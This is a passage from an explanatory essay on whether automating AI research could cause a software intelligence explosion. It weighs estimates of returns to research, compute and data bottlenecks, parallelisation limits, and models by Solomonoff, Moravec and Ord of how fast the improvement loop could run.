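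Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson similarly concluded in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that software progress probably outpaces the extra effort it requires. They compared rates of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with the growth in research effort. But they also measured effort by the number of human researchers, so the two studies could share an error.

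A steady record also lets researchers estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not each value separately, because values of 1.4 and 1 fit it exactly as well as 0.7 and 0.5. To separate them, researchers need periods when labour growth changed, and they have few of these for AI. The ratio is enough to tell whether progress accelerates, but how fast it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β.

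### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, which gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31. The next doubling therefore takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements alone take to double training efficiency.

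The second doubling then takes about 3.4 months, the third 2.6 and the fourth 2.0. Progress becomes ten times as fast when A^0.39 reaches 10, which takes about 8.5 doublings. Nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76), or about 17 months. By then, a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

The table repeats this calculation with other values, starting each time with a doubling of 4.5 months.

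| Case | λ | β | r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for nine doublings | Pace after nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months | 11 times today's |
| Both numbers halved | 0.70 | 0.505 | 1.39 | 87% | 25 months | 3.4 times today's |
| Exactly at the threshold | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 100% | 40.5 months | Same as today's |
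| Below the threshold | 0.71 | 1.01 | 0.70 | 123% | 107 months | 0.15 times today's |

The top two rows have the same r, but halving both numbers delays a tenfold pace from about 17 months to about 32, and raises the software improvement needed to reach it from a factor of about 370 to about 130,000. The size of that improvement matters because r can't stay above 1 for ever. Chan and colleagues accept that AI progress will eventually meet physical and computational limits, but they don't know how much improvement is possible before then. If software could become only 10,000 times more efficient, progress would reach a tenfold pace in the first case but not in the second.

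An r slightly above 1 would make little difference in practice. With a β of 1 and an r of 1.05, software would have to become 100 billion billion times better before progress was ten times as fast, which would take about ten years. In this model, automated research needs an r above 1 to keep accelerating, but that alone is far from enough for an intelligence explosion.

When r is above 1, the equation also reaches a mathematical singularity, after about 19 months in the first case. Chan and colleagues reject this as a literal forecast because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. Ord shows that growth to infinity would also require the time for each cycle of the loop to shrink rapidly towards zero.

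### A large speed-up without r above 1

All four cases start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump when machines take over the research, which could be large. The blog post *Unbundling the intelligence explosion* describes a model from a note on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The model gives 3.5 years of progress in the first year after full automation, even with an r of only 0.7 and no growth in computing power.

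For example, take the last row of the table and suppose that automation increases the effective research workforce tenfold overnight. With a λ of 0.71, progress immediately becomes about five times as fast, so the first doubling takes less than a month. Later doublings take progressively longer because r is below 1. Even so, the first year brings almost seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at today's pace.

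AI progress could therefore still become much faster for a period if r is below 1, but the speed-up would fade, making superintelligence harder to reach. How far AI gets before then depends on the size of the initial jump, which the historical estimates of r don't measure.

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of the automated workforce from computing power. OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on attempts lasting up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, which Chan and colleagues say could be off by about tenfold in either direction. They assume that an AI system as good as an expert would cost no more to run than today's systems.

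The equation gives absurd results for a workforce this large. Growing from 2,000 researchers to 20 million is a ten-thousandfold increase. With a λ of 1.40, progress would be about 400,000 times as fast, and a year's progress would take little more than a minute. Even with a λ of 0.70, it would take about 14 hours. Training a single leading model currently takes months, so extra labour must help far less at this scale than it did in the past. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few percent a year, and that the equations may not hold for extremely large workforces.

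### Problems with the estimates

To see how an estimate of r could be wrong, suppose software quality in some field rose sixteen-fold (four doublings) while the number of authors rose fourfold (two doublings). The estimate of r is then 4 ÷ 2, or 2.

Computing power also grew quickly during the years the real estimates cover, and some software improvements are worth much more on large computers. The transformer, the network design behind current language models, brings much larger gains when developers use a lot of computing power than when they use little. If two of the four doublings in the example happened only because computers grew, software research contributed the other two, and r is 1. Chan and colleagues expect this problem to bias the existing estimates upwards. It is particularly serious for a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips would stay roughly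 fixed.

The number of authors is a poor measure of labour. A narrow definition of a field leaves out people in neighbouring fields whose ideas it uses, and a broad one includes people who contribute nothing. These errors don't matter if the number of authors grows at the same rate as the labour that drives progress. But if that labour grew sixteen-fold in the example, r again falls from 2 to 1. If it grew more slowly than the number of authors, r is higher than 2.

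The estimate of λ is suspicious. A value of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually expect progress to less than double, because researchers duplicate one another's work and can't divide every problem into parts. Large teams may have advantages, such as specialisation, but the estimate more likely includes the effect of something else that was growing, such as computing power.

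If λ were 1 and β stayed at 1.01, r would be just under 1 and the acceleration in Chan and colleagues' calculation would disappear. However, the record constrains the ratio of λ to β better than it constrains either number alone, so a smaller λ would probably come with a smaller β. That makes the second row of the table more realistic than the first. Progress would still accelerate, but more slowly.

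Automated researchers might duplicate one another's work even more than people do, since a laboratory would run many copies of the same few models. Narayanan points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and expects AI to make this worse because people who rely on similar models develop similar ideas. It may be too early to know whether this will harm AI companies.

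Other problems could make the true r higher than the estimates. Most estimates cover only the main phase of training and ignore later improvements, such as further training of a finished AI model or better software tools for it to use. The model behind the estimates may also give too little weight to researchers' capability. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a gain in capability adds more to the effective workforce than a count of researchers would show.

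The estimates may not measure the right kind of progress. They track the efficiency of training, while the size of an automated workforce depends most directly on the efficiency of running finished models. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both. Current evidence suggests that r is somewhat more likely than not to be above 1, but the known errors are easily large enough to put it above or below 1.

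### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

Naam (2026) makes the best-known recent argument that r-like feedback is far too weak to sustain itself, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, a September essay on Noah Smith's blog. Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI and expects extremely rapid progress compared with other technologies, but calculates from current data that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away.

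Smith summarises two supporting arguments. The first is that OpenAI's data show AI automating only short pieces of the research process. The second is that diminishing returns mean each gain in capability should speed up research by less than the last, and that faster progress will need exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign yet that AI progress was accelerating.

That last point predates METR's report on Anthropic, which appeared less than six weeks later and found an acceleration. Smith presents the report as evidence for the other side, but cautions that it uses Anthropic's own index of capability. The report removes one of Naam's reasons for thinking the feedback is weak, though it doesn't show that the feedback can sustain itself.

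The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas give Naam's view some support. According to Smith, they agree that AI progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it costs more than the one before. They also fitted an economic model, which suggested that ideas in AI research are probably becoming harder to find, making an intelligence explosion less likely. Rising costs alone can't settle the matter, because they show only that β is above zero, which was also true of chips when r was about 5. Much of the extra money has also gone on computing power, whose effect is hard to separate from that of labour.

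Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view from Naam, arguing that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AI suddenly became excellent, because developers can check the answers and give models thousands of rounds of practice. Smith quotes Patel's claim that plenty of easy progress remains for researchers who combine great persistence with a superhuman ability to connect ideas from different fields. Patel adds that current AI systems already work at about ten times human speed.

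Patel thinks many discoveries remain that people were never equipped to make (in Thorstad's terms, fish still in the pond). AI's recent results on old mathematical problems suggest that this can be true. But those problems had accumulated over decades, and solving many of them at once doesn't show how much harder the next ones will be. Patel's argument therefore gives stronger support for a large jump when AI takes over the research than for an r above 1 afterwards.

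In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel would dramatically increase what AI can do. This amounts to claiming that λ is small for very large workforces, which is plausible because the equation gives absurd results when applied to 20 million researchers. If β stays the same as λ falls, r falls too. A company could then have millions of automated researchers whose progress slowed with every improvement.

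The figure of five to ten is harder to assess. Naam's chart of the loop's strength links to the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and colleagues. Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged in their note for METR that the model's numerical estimates are very loose. Naam admits that the conclusion could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, and that everyone needs better data.

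Naam may also be measuring something different from Chan and colleagues. The estimates of r apply to research after full automation, whereas data from 2026 come from laboratories where people still do much of the work. Suppose a 1% improvement in software adds only s% to the effective research workforce, because the number of people is fixed. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(sλ−β), and progress accelerates only if s × r is above 1. If r is 1.39, s must exceed about 0.72.

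If today's feedback were five to ten times too weak, s × r would be between 0.1 and 0.2. With the same r, s would then be about 0.07 to 0.14. Naam could therefore be right about the present loop even if progress would accelerate once s approached 1. Naam's figure would rule out a software-driven explosion only if the feedback stayed below the threshold after machines had taken over the rest of the work.

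This is hard to settle from historical records, because labour and computing power grew together. Ho and Whitfill call for experiments. For example, a company could give several teams the same computing power but different numbers of automated researchers, then compare how much each team improved a model. If a team with ten times as many automated researchers made barely any more progress, Naam's case would be much stronger. If it made nearly ten times as much progress, the remaining question about r would be how quickly further improvements became harder to find. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers.

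## Whether computing power or hard tasks hold research back

The research equation behind r has labour as its only input. Actual AI research also uses computing power, data and, so far, human judgement. If one of these grows slowly while automated labour multiplies, it may limit the pace of research. Thorstad uses such bottlenecks as a separate argument against sustained self-improvement, since a process with many necessary parts can't keep speeding up if one of them doesn't.

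Suppose a research project takes ten hours and AI makes nine of them instantaneous. The project still takes an hour, so it is only ten times as fast. In general, if AI makes a share p of the work instantaneous, the speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − p), which is 2 for half the work, 10 for 90% and 100 for 99%. Programmers call this Amdahl's law. Further progress on tasks AI already does well therefore soon adds little to the overall speed. If AI did the nine hours' work a hundred times faster, the project would be 9.2 times as fast, and making that work instantaneous would only raise the speed-up to 10. Once those nine hours are instantaneous, automating nine-tenths of the remaining hour would make the project ten times faster again.

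This arithmetic assumes that research always needs the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, researchers who are short of chips can spend longer choosing experiments, and a laboratory with too few researchers can run more experiments instead. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how far one input can replace another.

### More researchers on the same chips

The usual formula is the constant-elasticity production function:

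Y = [aK^ρ + (1 − a)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is research output, K is computing power, L is research labour (human or automated) and a is the weight on computing power. ρ (rho) equals (σ − 1) ÷ σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher.

With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes:

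Y = 1 ÷ (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

If K and L are both 1, Y is also 1. Ten times as much labour raises Y to 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05), or 1.82. As labour grows without limit, the second term approaches zero and Y approaches 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, so the laboratory cannot more than double its output by adding researchers without adding chips.

The table shows output for other elasticities, with equal weights and computing power fixed at 1.

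| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,000 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

When the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is below 1, the two are complements, and the scarcer one limits output. Above 1, they are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. Elasticities of 0.83 and 1 imply almost the same output with ten times the labour, but outputs about fortyfold apart with a million times the labour. Evidence from modest changes in labour is therefore a poor guide to what millions of automated researchers would produce.

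Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) converts economists' estimates for other industries into ceilings on the pace of AI software progress, ranging from about 2 to 100 times the current pace. An estimate of 0.7 for US manufacturing implies a ceiling of five or six times the current pace. Epoch AI cited that estimate when it argued that a software-driven explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold.

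### When a ceiling meets harder ideas

Even with research effort at a ceiling of 32 times today's level, progress would slow, because each discovery makes the next one harder. If β is 1, every doubling of software quality halves the pace that the same effort achieves. If labour became unlimited overnight, progress would start at 32 times today's pace, fast enough to make a year's progress in less than two weeks. The pace would fall to 16 times today's after one doubling of software quality and return to today's after the fifth. If a doubling now takes 4.5 months, those five would take a little over six months instead of 22.5. With a ceiling of 6, progress would return to today's pace after a sixfold gain in efficiency, which roughly reproduces Epoch AI's conclusion.

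If chips are fixed and the elasticity is below 1, an r above 1 doesn't produce lasting acceleration. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that acceleration would last in this case only if ideas became easier to find as software improved. They consider this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then also set off an intelligence explosion. If the elasticity is above 1, r has to exceed 1, the usual threshold. If the elasticity is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. With equal weights, r would have to be above 2, and all the central estimates by Ho and Whitfill are below 2.

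### What AI companies' spending shows

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity for AI research from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that decade, computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers. If a company doubled its computing power per employee whenever researchers' relative cost doubled, the elasticity would be 1. A stronger response would mean that the company could easily replace researchers with computing power, or the reverse.

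By this test, researchers and computing power are good substitutes, with an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu then replaced computing power with the number of experiments it could support at close to the scale of the largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

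The same purchases can support both results because the largest models grew so quickly. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment at 1% of the largest run's size then costs ten times as much as before. In those years companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on chips. If they were buying calculations, they were switching to something that had become cheaper, which suggests that substitution is easy. If they were buying experiments scaled to the largest models, they were spending more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because they couldn't do without it.

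Whitfill and Wu repeated the analysis with different subsets and assumptions, including these:

| Data | Elasticity with computing power | Elasticity with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| All, with computing prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as qualitatively similar throughout. But an elasticity of 0.89 falls below the threshold of 1, so even the more favourable version of the model might have a ceiling, though a high one of roughly 300 times today's output if the inputs are weighted equally.

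The data are weak. Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe how much computing power each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. That figure came from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs took only 10%. An error that stayed constant over time wouldn't affect the elasticity, but if the true ratio shifted over the decade, both elasticity estimates could be wrong. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier one could be badly wrong. The staff figures also include people in operations and product work, and many of the wage figures come from job postings and similar sources.

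### Whether useful experiments must grow with the largest models

Better data might narrow these estimates, but the gap between them comes from the question of whether an experiment has to be near the size of the largest models to be useful. Better software makes experiments and the largest training runs more efficient in the same proportion, so a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. If only those experiments matter, millions of automated researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. Chan and colleagues accept that, on the limited data available, a software-driven explosion would then be impossible.

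There is evidence that scale matters. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) presents research from XLab, a group at the University of Chicago, and reports that the algorithmic improvements that raise capabilities most at scale are the ones that need the most computing power to find and validate. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that better algorithms improved the efficiency of the main phase of training about 2.5-fold a year at the frontier but only 1.5-fold at small scale.

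Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version with the formula C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms, T is training compute and min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A from 10 to 1,000 adds nothing until the laboratory gets more chips. They also note that past algorithms may have favoured large scale only because developers expected to keep scaling up. A laboratory with a fixed stock of chips would have a strong reason to look for different kinds of improvement.

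Forethought replies to the compute objection that software twice as efficient lets a laboratory run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. This answers the objection only if experiments at that level stay useful as the most capable systems improve. Forethought also argues that researchers can learn from ever smaller experiments and extrapolate, which Chan and colleagues say is already possible from very small scales. A washing-machine factory can't make its tests a thousand times smaller, so estimates from manufacturing probably exaggerate the bottleneck. Abundant researchers could also choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and make every part of the code more efficient.

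There is some historical evidence that limited computing power need not hold AI research back. According to Forethought, training runs have grown much faster over the past decade than the world's supply of AI computing power. The world can therefore run fewer experiments close in size to the largest training runs than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving. If such experiments were indispensable, progress should have slowed. But the leading companies also raised their spending on experiments enormously, so the number each could run may not have fallen.

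Low ceilings also conflict with researchers' impressions. In a survey that Forethought cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. These are guesses from a very small sample, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim that unlimited superhuman labour could speed up progress by a factor of at most 2, or even 6.

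Forethought thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, computing power would hardly restrain the early stages of an explosion but could well stop it later. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion despite this bottleneck at 10% to 40%, where an explosion means that software alone raises effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year. The replies make a good case against very low ceilings. But nobody has tried to improve software by five more orders of magnitude on the same chips, so they provide much less evidence about whether that is possible.

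Automated researchers also need chips, which leaves fewer for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The company evidently finds the agents worth the chips, but no laboratory has published how much of its research budget they use.

### Tasks that resist automation

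Even with unlimited chips, research might slow down if people still had to do part of it. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed this possibility for the whole economy, treating production as a set of tasks that machines gradually take over. If the tasks are complements, the ones that improve slowly account for more and more of the total cost, a pattern known as the Baumol effect. Similarly, if AI takes over nine hours of a ten-hour research project, the remaining hour grows from a tenth of the human work to all of it. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is why Aghion and colleagues stress full automation as the condition for explosive growth.

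But the set of hard tasks could shrink. If the share of work that only people can do fell from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the maximum speed-up would rise from 10-fold to 20-fold and then to 40-fold. Research could keep accelerating without ever being fully automated if that share shrank fast enough.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a model of an innovation network, in which research or automation in one sector makes research in others more productive, as with software and chip design. In the model, higher economic output also pays for more research. Growth accelerates if these two feedback effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors produces a mathematical singularity within six years. The result holds despite bottlenecks if automation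 spreads quickly enough.

That is a substantial condition. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they will hold back the rest. The result also depends on progress in hardware and on growing output, so it only indirectly supports an explosion from software alone.

Within software, AI may be much better at improving some things than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a time and then stalls. Suppose an AI system needs two processes that each use half of its computing power. If AI eliminated the computing needed for one but couldn't improve the other, the system would become only twice as efficient, the same limit as with an elasticity of 0.5. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already achieves 50% of a chip's theoretical maximum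 performance, research can at most double that. A sharp acceleration would therefore be weak evidence of an explosion if it came mainly from parts of the system that were easy to optimise.

### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli compares the speed at which research is being automated with the speed a software-driven explosion would need. Tadepalli's model separates progress into capability, which is the share of research tasks AI can do at all, and efficiency, which is how much research AI gets done per unit of computing power on those tasks. In it, an explosion requires both to improve quickly, and neither can make up for the other.

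If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck. When AI can do a share α (alpha) of the tasks and has unlimited capacity for them, total research capacity still can't exceed

L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

where L is the number of human researchers and σ is now the elasticity between research tasks. With an elasticity of zero and 90% of tasks automated, the limit is 10L, as in the ten-hour project. With Tadepalli's main estimate of 0.61 it is about 370L, because extra work on automated tasks can partly replace work on the rest. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, so each task gets less. Total capacity can't exceed what the people and the existing chips supply between them.

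Tadepalli expresses each condition as a return on research, which must exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research labour. AI's efficiency on given tasks has risen about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading laboratories have grown about 2.4-fold. Dividing the logarithms of these figures (0.92 ÷ 0.86) gives a return of 1.07.

The capability return is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Software progress would then shrink the share of work that only people can do by roughly two-thirds a year, which gives a return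 of 3.45.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

| Condition | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations in which it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency return above 1 | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability return above 1 | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both above 1 | | | 49% |

Tadepalli makes clear that the 49% depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence, so it isn't the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of simulations, which is a more robust finding and suggests that a sceptic who relies only on hard-to-automate tasks may have picked the wrong bottleneck.

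Estimates of efficiency progress vary more than those of any other input. A low estimate can be derived from work by Gundlach and colleagues, who accounted for a nearly 7,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. Only about 2.6-fold of that gain came from improvements that work equally well at any scale. If only these improvements counted, the efficiency return would be about 0.1. That is too pessimistic for a laboratory that already has enormous computers, since improvements that need scale would still work there. Even so, the doubt about scale affects this estimate too.

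The model leaves out experimental computing power, so the 49% doesn't account for the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu tried to measure. The capability figure may also be too high. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes an expert, but choosing a research direction might take an afternoon and still be harder to automate than a month of programming. But the model also doesn't allow for complete automation, and it counts research judgement better than any human's only as extra efficiency. Either simplification could make an explosion more likely than the simulations suggest.

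### How many researchers can work at once

The equation behind r assumes that doubling the research workforce speeds up progress by the same proportion, however large the workforce already is. Trammell argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this can't be right. A factory can make twice as many goods with twice as many workers and machines, but two research teams that do the same work produce only one discovery. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the research into different tasks and combine the results.

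Trammell gives the example of raising a robot factory's productivity. No number of engineers with today's tools could double it in ten minutes, because they have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over. A good simulator would let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology", and Anthropic's system for coordinating teams of agents is an existing example. Progress depends on the research workforce or on this technology, whichever is scarcer.

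Whether an explosion follows depends on how fast the technology improves. If it keeps up with the growth in the number of automated researchers, the usual conclusions about r still hold. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves just fast enough to support steady exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it.

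New copies of an AI model can start with everything the others know, without years of training, and can share code and results. Trammell therefore expects a large one-off jump in how many researchers can work together usefully. But copies of one model think alike, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. Developers could eventually make their agents more varied, though today's agents are much less varied than a human team of the same size.

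Nobody knows where the limit is. Trammell thinks that automating research will probably still produce a technological explosion, and that a lack of researchers has usually held back progress more than a lack of ways to coordinate them. But that experience comes from workforces that grew slowly. Like Ho and Whitfill, Trammell suggests experiments. Researchers could give ever larger groups of agents the same problem and a fixed time to solve it, then see when added agents start duplicating one another's work and whether better coordination tools delay this.

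### Data where answers come slowly

A shortage of training data could also limit progress. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. Human experts can write demonstrations, but they may struggle to write useful ones for a system that is better than they are. In mathematics, coding and much of AI research, AI systems can partly avoid this limit by learning from attempts that a computer can check, but they can't do so in fields such as biology, where feedback is slow.

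How much a shortage of data matters depends partly on where past progress came from. Cunningham and colleagues quote the researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", such as better filtering of training text and better material for later training. Filtering is probably a one-off gain. AI could help produce material for later training by designing practice tasks, though developers are only beginning to learn how to do that well. Cunningham and colleagues also cite researchers who argue that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, a shortage would be much less of an obstacle.

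Even a severe shortage of data might not stop the improvement loop. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI find better algorithms from the broad ones that matter for most other work. The loop needs only the narrow ones. AI could therefore improve quickly at optimising AI systems, and probably at mathematics and programming, but much more gradually in fields with slow feedback. Progress would have accelerated on the tasks that developers can measure without yet producing superintelligence.

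The gap might close if an advanced but narrow system discovered how to learn from far fewer examples, or how to keep learning while in use. Cunningham and colleagues consider this possible, since such a method could also raise the scores the system was built to improve. Without such a method, a laboratory might have millions of superhuman AI programmers whose knowledge of biology grew only as fast as people could run experiments on living cells.

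## How fast the loop can turn and where it must stop

Waiting for cells to grow or a training run to finish delays the next improvement, no matter how many researchers a laboratory has. Ord uses the term "generation time" for the time it takes to go round the improvement loop once. The generation time largely determines whether growth could ever reach infinity, and it limits how soon superintelligence could arrive.

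### The speed argument

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, asked what would happen if machines joined the research that makes computing cheaper. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while the number of computer scientists stays the same. Once there are as many artificial scientists as human ones, the cost halves every two years. Cheaper computing then makes more artificial scientists affordable, and they bring the cost down even faster.

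Let c be the size of the scientific community, human and artificial, and x the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. If R is the rate of spending on artificial scientists, then:

dc/dt = Rx and (1/x) × dx/dt = 0.173c

The number 0.173 makes x double every four years when c stays at 1. The equations make c infinite at a finite date, whatever the budget. If a year's spending at the starting price would buy the equivalent of the whole human community, R is 1 and the date is a little over four and a half years away. With a tenth of that budget, the date is about 11 years away, and with a hundredth, about 21. Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, but thought the community could very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of the tenth-budget case.

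Later writers usually reduce the argument to Yudkowsky's 1996 series, in which doubling times of two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. A speed explosion and an intelligence explosion could each happen without the other, but the two work well together. If each machine is also 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th machine is the first to be over 100 times as intelligent as people, and it arrives within the same four years.

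In this series, the 49th machine would have to follow the 48th in less than a millionth of a second, and nobody can design, build and switch on a computer that quickly. A defender of the argument needs to know how much of it still holds if the intervals can't keep getting shorter.

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) examined how much the feedback could be weakened. In his model, computers produce knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power. If each addition to knowledge multiplies that power, growth reaches infinity, as in Solomonoff's model. To Moravec's surprise, growth still reaches infinity if power rises only as the square of knowledge. If power rises only in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential and stays finite.

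### Faster than exponential but never infinite

Economists' models usually make the speed of progress depend on a power of A, the quality of AI:

dA/dt = kA^m

The equation for fully automated research has this form, with m = 1 + λ − β. If m is above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took (76% in Chan and colleagues' example), so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. All super-exponential growth in these models therefore ends in a mathematical singularity.

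Ord shows that this result comes from the choice of formula. Suppose instead that:

dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate is now log A, which rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But each doubling of A only adds a fixed amount to the growth rate. Successive doublings take times that shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼, and their sum eventually passes any number. A therefore never becomes infinite, but grows doubly exponentially, like a number whose count of zeros doubles every year, from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million.

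Growth like this could occur if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred this formula because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found that a change as small as squaring the logarithm brings the infinity back. Ord agrees that only a narrow range of formulas lies between exponential growth and a singularity, and would treat the matter as a footnote if AI improved smoothly.

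### Improvement in steps

AI doesn't improve smoothly, because a laboratory has to finish a better system before that system can help with the next one. Suppose AI capability, A, starts at 1 and grows at a rate of A² per year. If the growth is continuous, A becomes infinite after exactly one year. If the gains arrive once a year instead, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. This is still extremely fast, but A is only 2 after the first year, when continuous growth would have made it infinite.

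If every step in the loop takes the same amount of time, growth cannot become infinite in a finite time, however large the gains. Only a finite number of steps fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The same is true if the steps get shorter but never fall below some minimum duration.

Ord's theorem states exactly what a mathematical singularity requires. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the steps, and ΔA₁, ΔA₂, ΔA₃ the gains they bring. A reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

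- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … adds up to a finite total.
- ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows beyond every bound.

If the step times have no finite total, only finitely many steps happen before any given date, so A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can't rise by more than that total, even after infinitely many steps. If the step times have a finite total and the gains don't, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time and carry A past every level.

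The table applies the condition on time to four patterns, each starting with a two-year step, and shows the total time elapsed after 3, 10 and 100 steps.

| Length of the steps | 3 steps | 10 steps | 100 steps | All steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each time: 2, 1, ½ … | 3.5 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4 years |
| 2 ÷ n²: 2, ½, 2/9 … | 2.7 years | 3.1 years | 3.3 years | 3.3 years |
| 2 ÷ n: 2, 1, ⅔ … | 3.7 years | 5.9 years | 10.4 years | No limit |
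| Halves, but never below three months | 3.5 years | 5.3 years | 27.8 years | No limit |

Only the patterns in the top two rows allow a singularity. In the third row the steps do shrink towards zero, but too slowly.

Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In two of Ord's examples, the speed of the loop matters far more than the size of each improvement. In the first, the time per step shrinks as 1/n and each step multiplies A by 2^A, an enormous gain, but A never becomes infinite. In the second, the time per step shrinks as 1/n^1.01 and the gains shrink as 1/n, but A becomes infinite, after about a century if the first step takes a year.

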